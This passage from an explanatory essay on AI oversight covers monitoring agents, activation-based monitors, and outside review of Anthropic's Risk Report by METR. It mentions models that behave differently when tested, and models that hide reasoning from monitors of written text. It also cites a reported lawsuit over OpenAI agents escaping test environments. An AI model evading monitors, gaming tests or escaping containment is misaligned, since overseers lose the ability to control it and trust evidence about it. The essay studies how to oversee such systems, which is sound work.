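Van de Poel suggested that agents help monitor other agents, and they now have to do much of this work because people cannot look at every action. 日本時事新聞 reports, for example, that OpenAI used 10,000 agents together in one research project. As a result, someone has to check the monitoring agents, and the people in charge increasingly judge a system by what other systems report about it.

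Some of OpenAI's methods could help distinguish the causes of a bad result. Before employees work with a new model, the company replays records of earlier programming tasks to see how the model behaves. If it gives an older model the same tasks, it can find out whether the models differ or only their circumstances do. After release, the company looks both for users who misuse a model and for models that misbehave on their own, which roughly matches the distinction between van de Poel's first two loops.

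However, good results during research are weak evidence of which values a model embodies. OpenAI admits that it can't yet rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm at that stage, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. If no harm occurs, these barriers may have prevented it. On van de Poel's relaxed definition, the whole system could then embody safety because of the barriers and monitors that people designed for it, even if the model did not. This difference matters when the model moves to the next stage, where it is no longer isolated.

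### Reading a model's internal activity

Most monitoring relies on a model's outputs and on the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that researchers at Anthropic worry this will become less effective because more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

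Researchers are therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes between receiving a text and producing one. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to turn these numbers, which mean nothing to a human reader, into ordinary text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

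If these monitors become reliable, they could help distinguish a model that has learned to be honest from one that has only learned to avoid detectable mistakes. The two models could give the same answers in training, but perhaps with different activations. The monitors would therefore give people better evidence about whether a model has the values they chose for it. People would still have to choose those values, interpret the text the monitors produce, and decide which patterns count as dishonest.

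Models that can recognize when someone is testing them weaken all evidence from tests, because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Outside review

Who does the monitoring also matters, because companies have reasons to judge their own systems leniently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring of how employees use its models and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A blog post about it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help guard against chemical and biological weapons, during which an absence of alarms would not have been evidence of safety.

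METR, an organization that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or the models' training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

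Realized safety is weak evidence of embodied safety. A model that does no harm because it can't may embody safety no more than a blunt knife does. Its record would then give no assurance that a more capable successor would be safe.

The review had its own limits, since Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

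Better access does not settle where the thresholds should be. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets these thresholds, and its *Risk Report* lists a new version of this one among the changes since the previous report. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold, as the bank can for its five-point limit. But when a company sets a limit, measures its own models against it and can later change it, outsiders need to see the reasons for each step.

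The measurements are also immature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can check whether a bank's approval gap is under five points, but nobody has an equally clear measure for most of the values that developers want language models to embody.

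OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers should have to document their evidence before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ideally, these documents would be *safety cases*, the structured, evidence-based arguments used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration, because new abilities can emerge at each level of capability and make it hard to argue as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

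Governments may also intervene. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments, and that the state is asking a court to order safeguards. A court could then decide some questions that van de Poel's proposal leaves open, including which failures a developer must prevent and how much evidence of prevention it must have.
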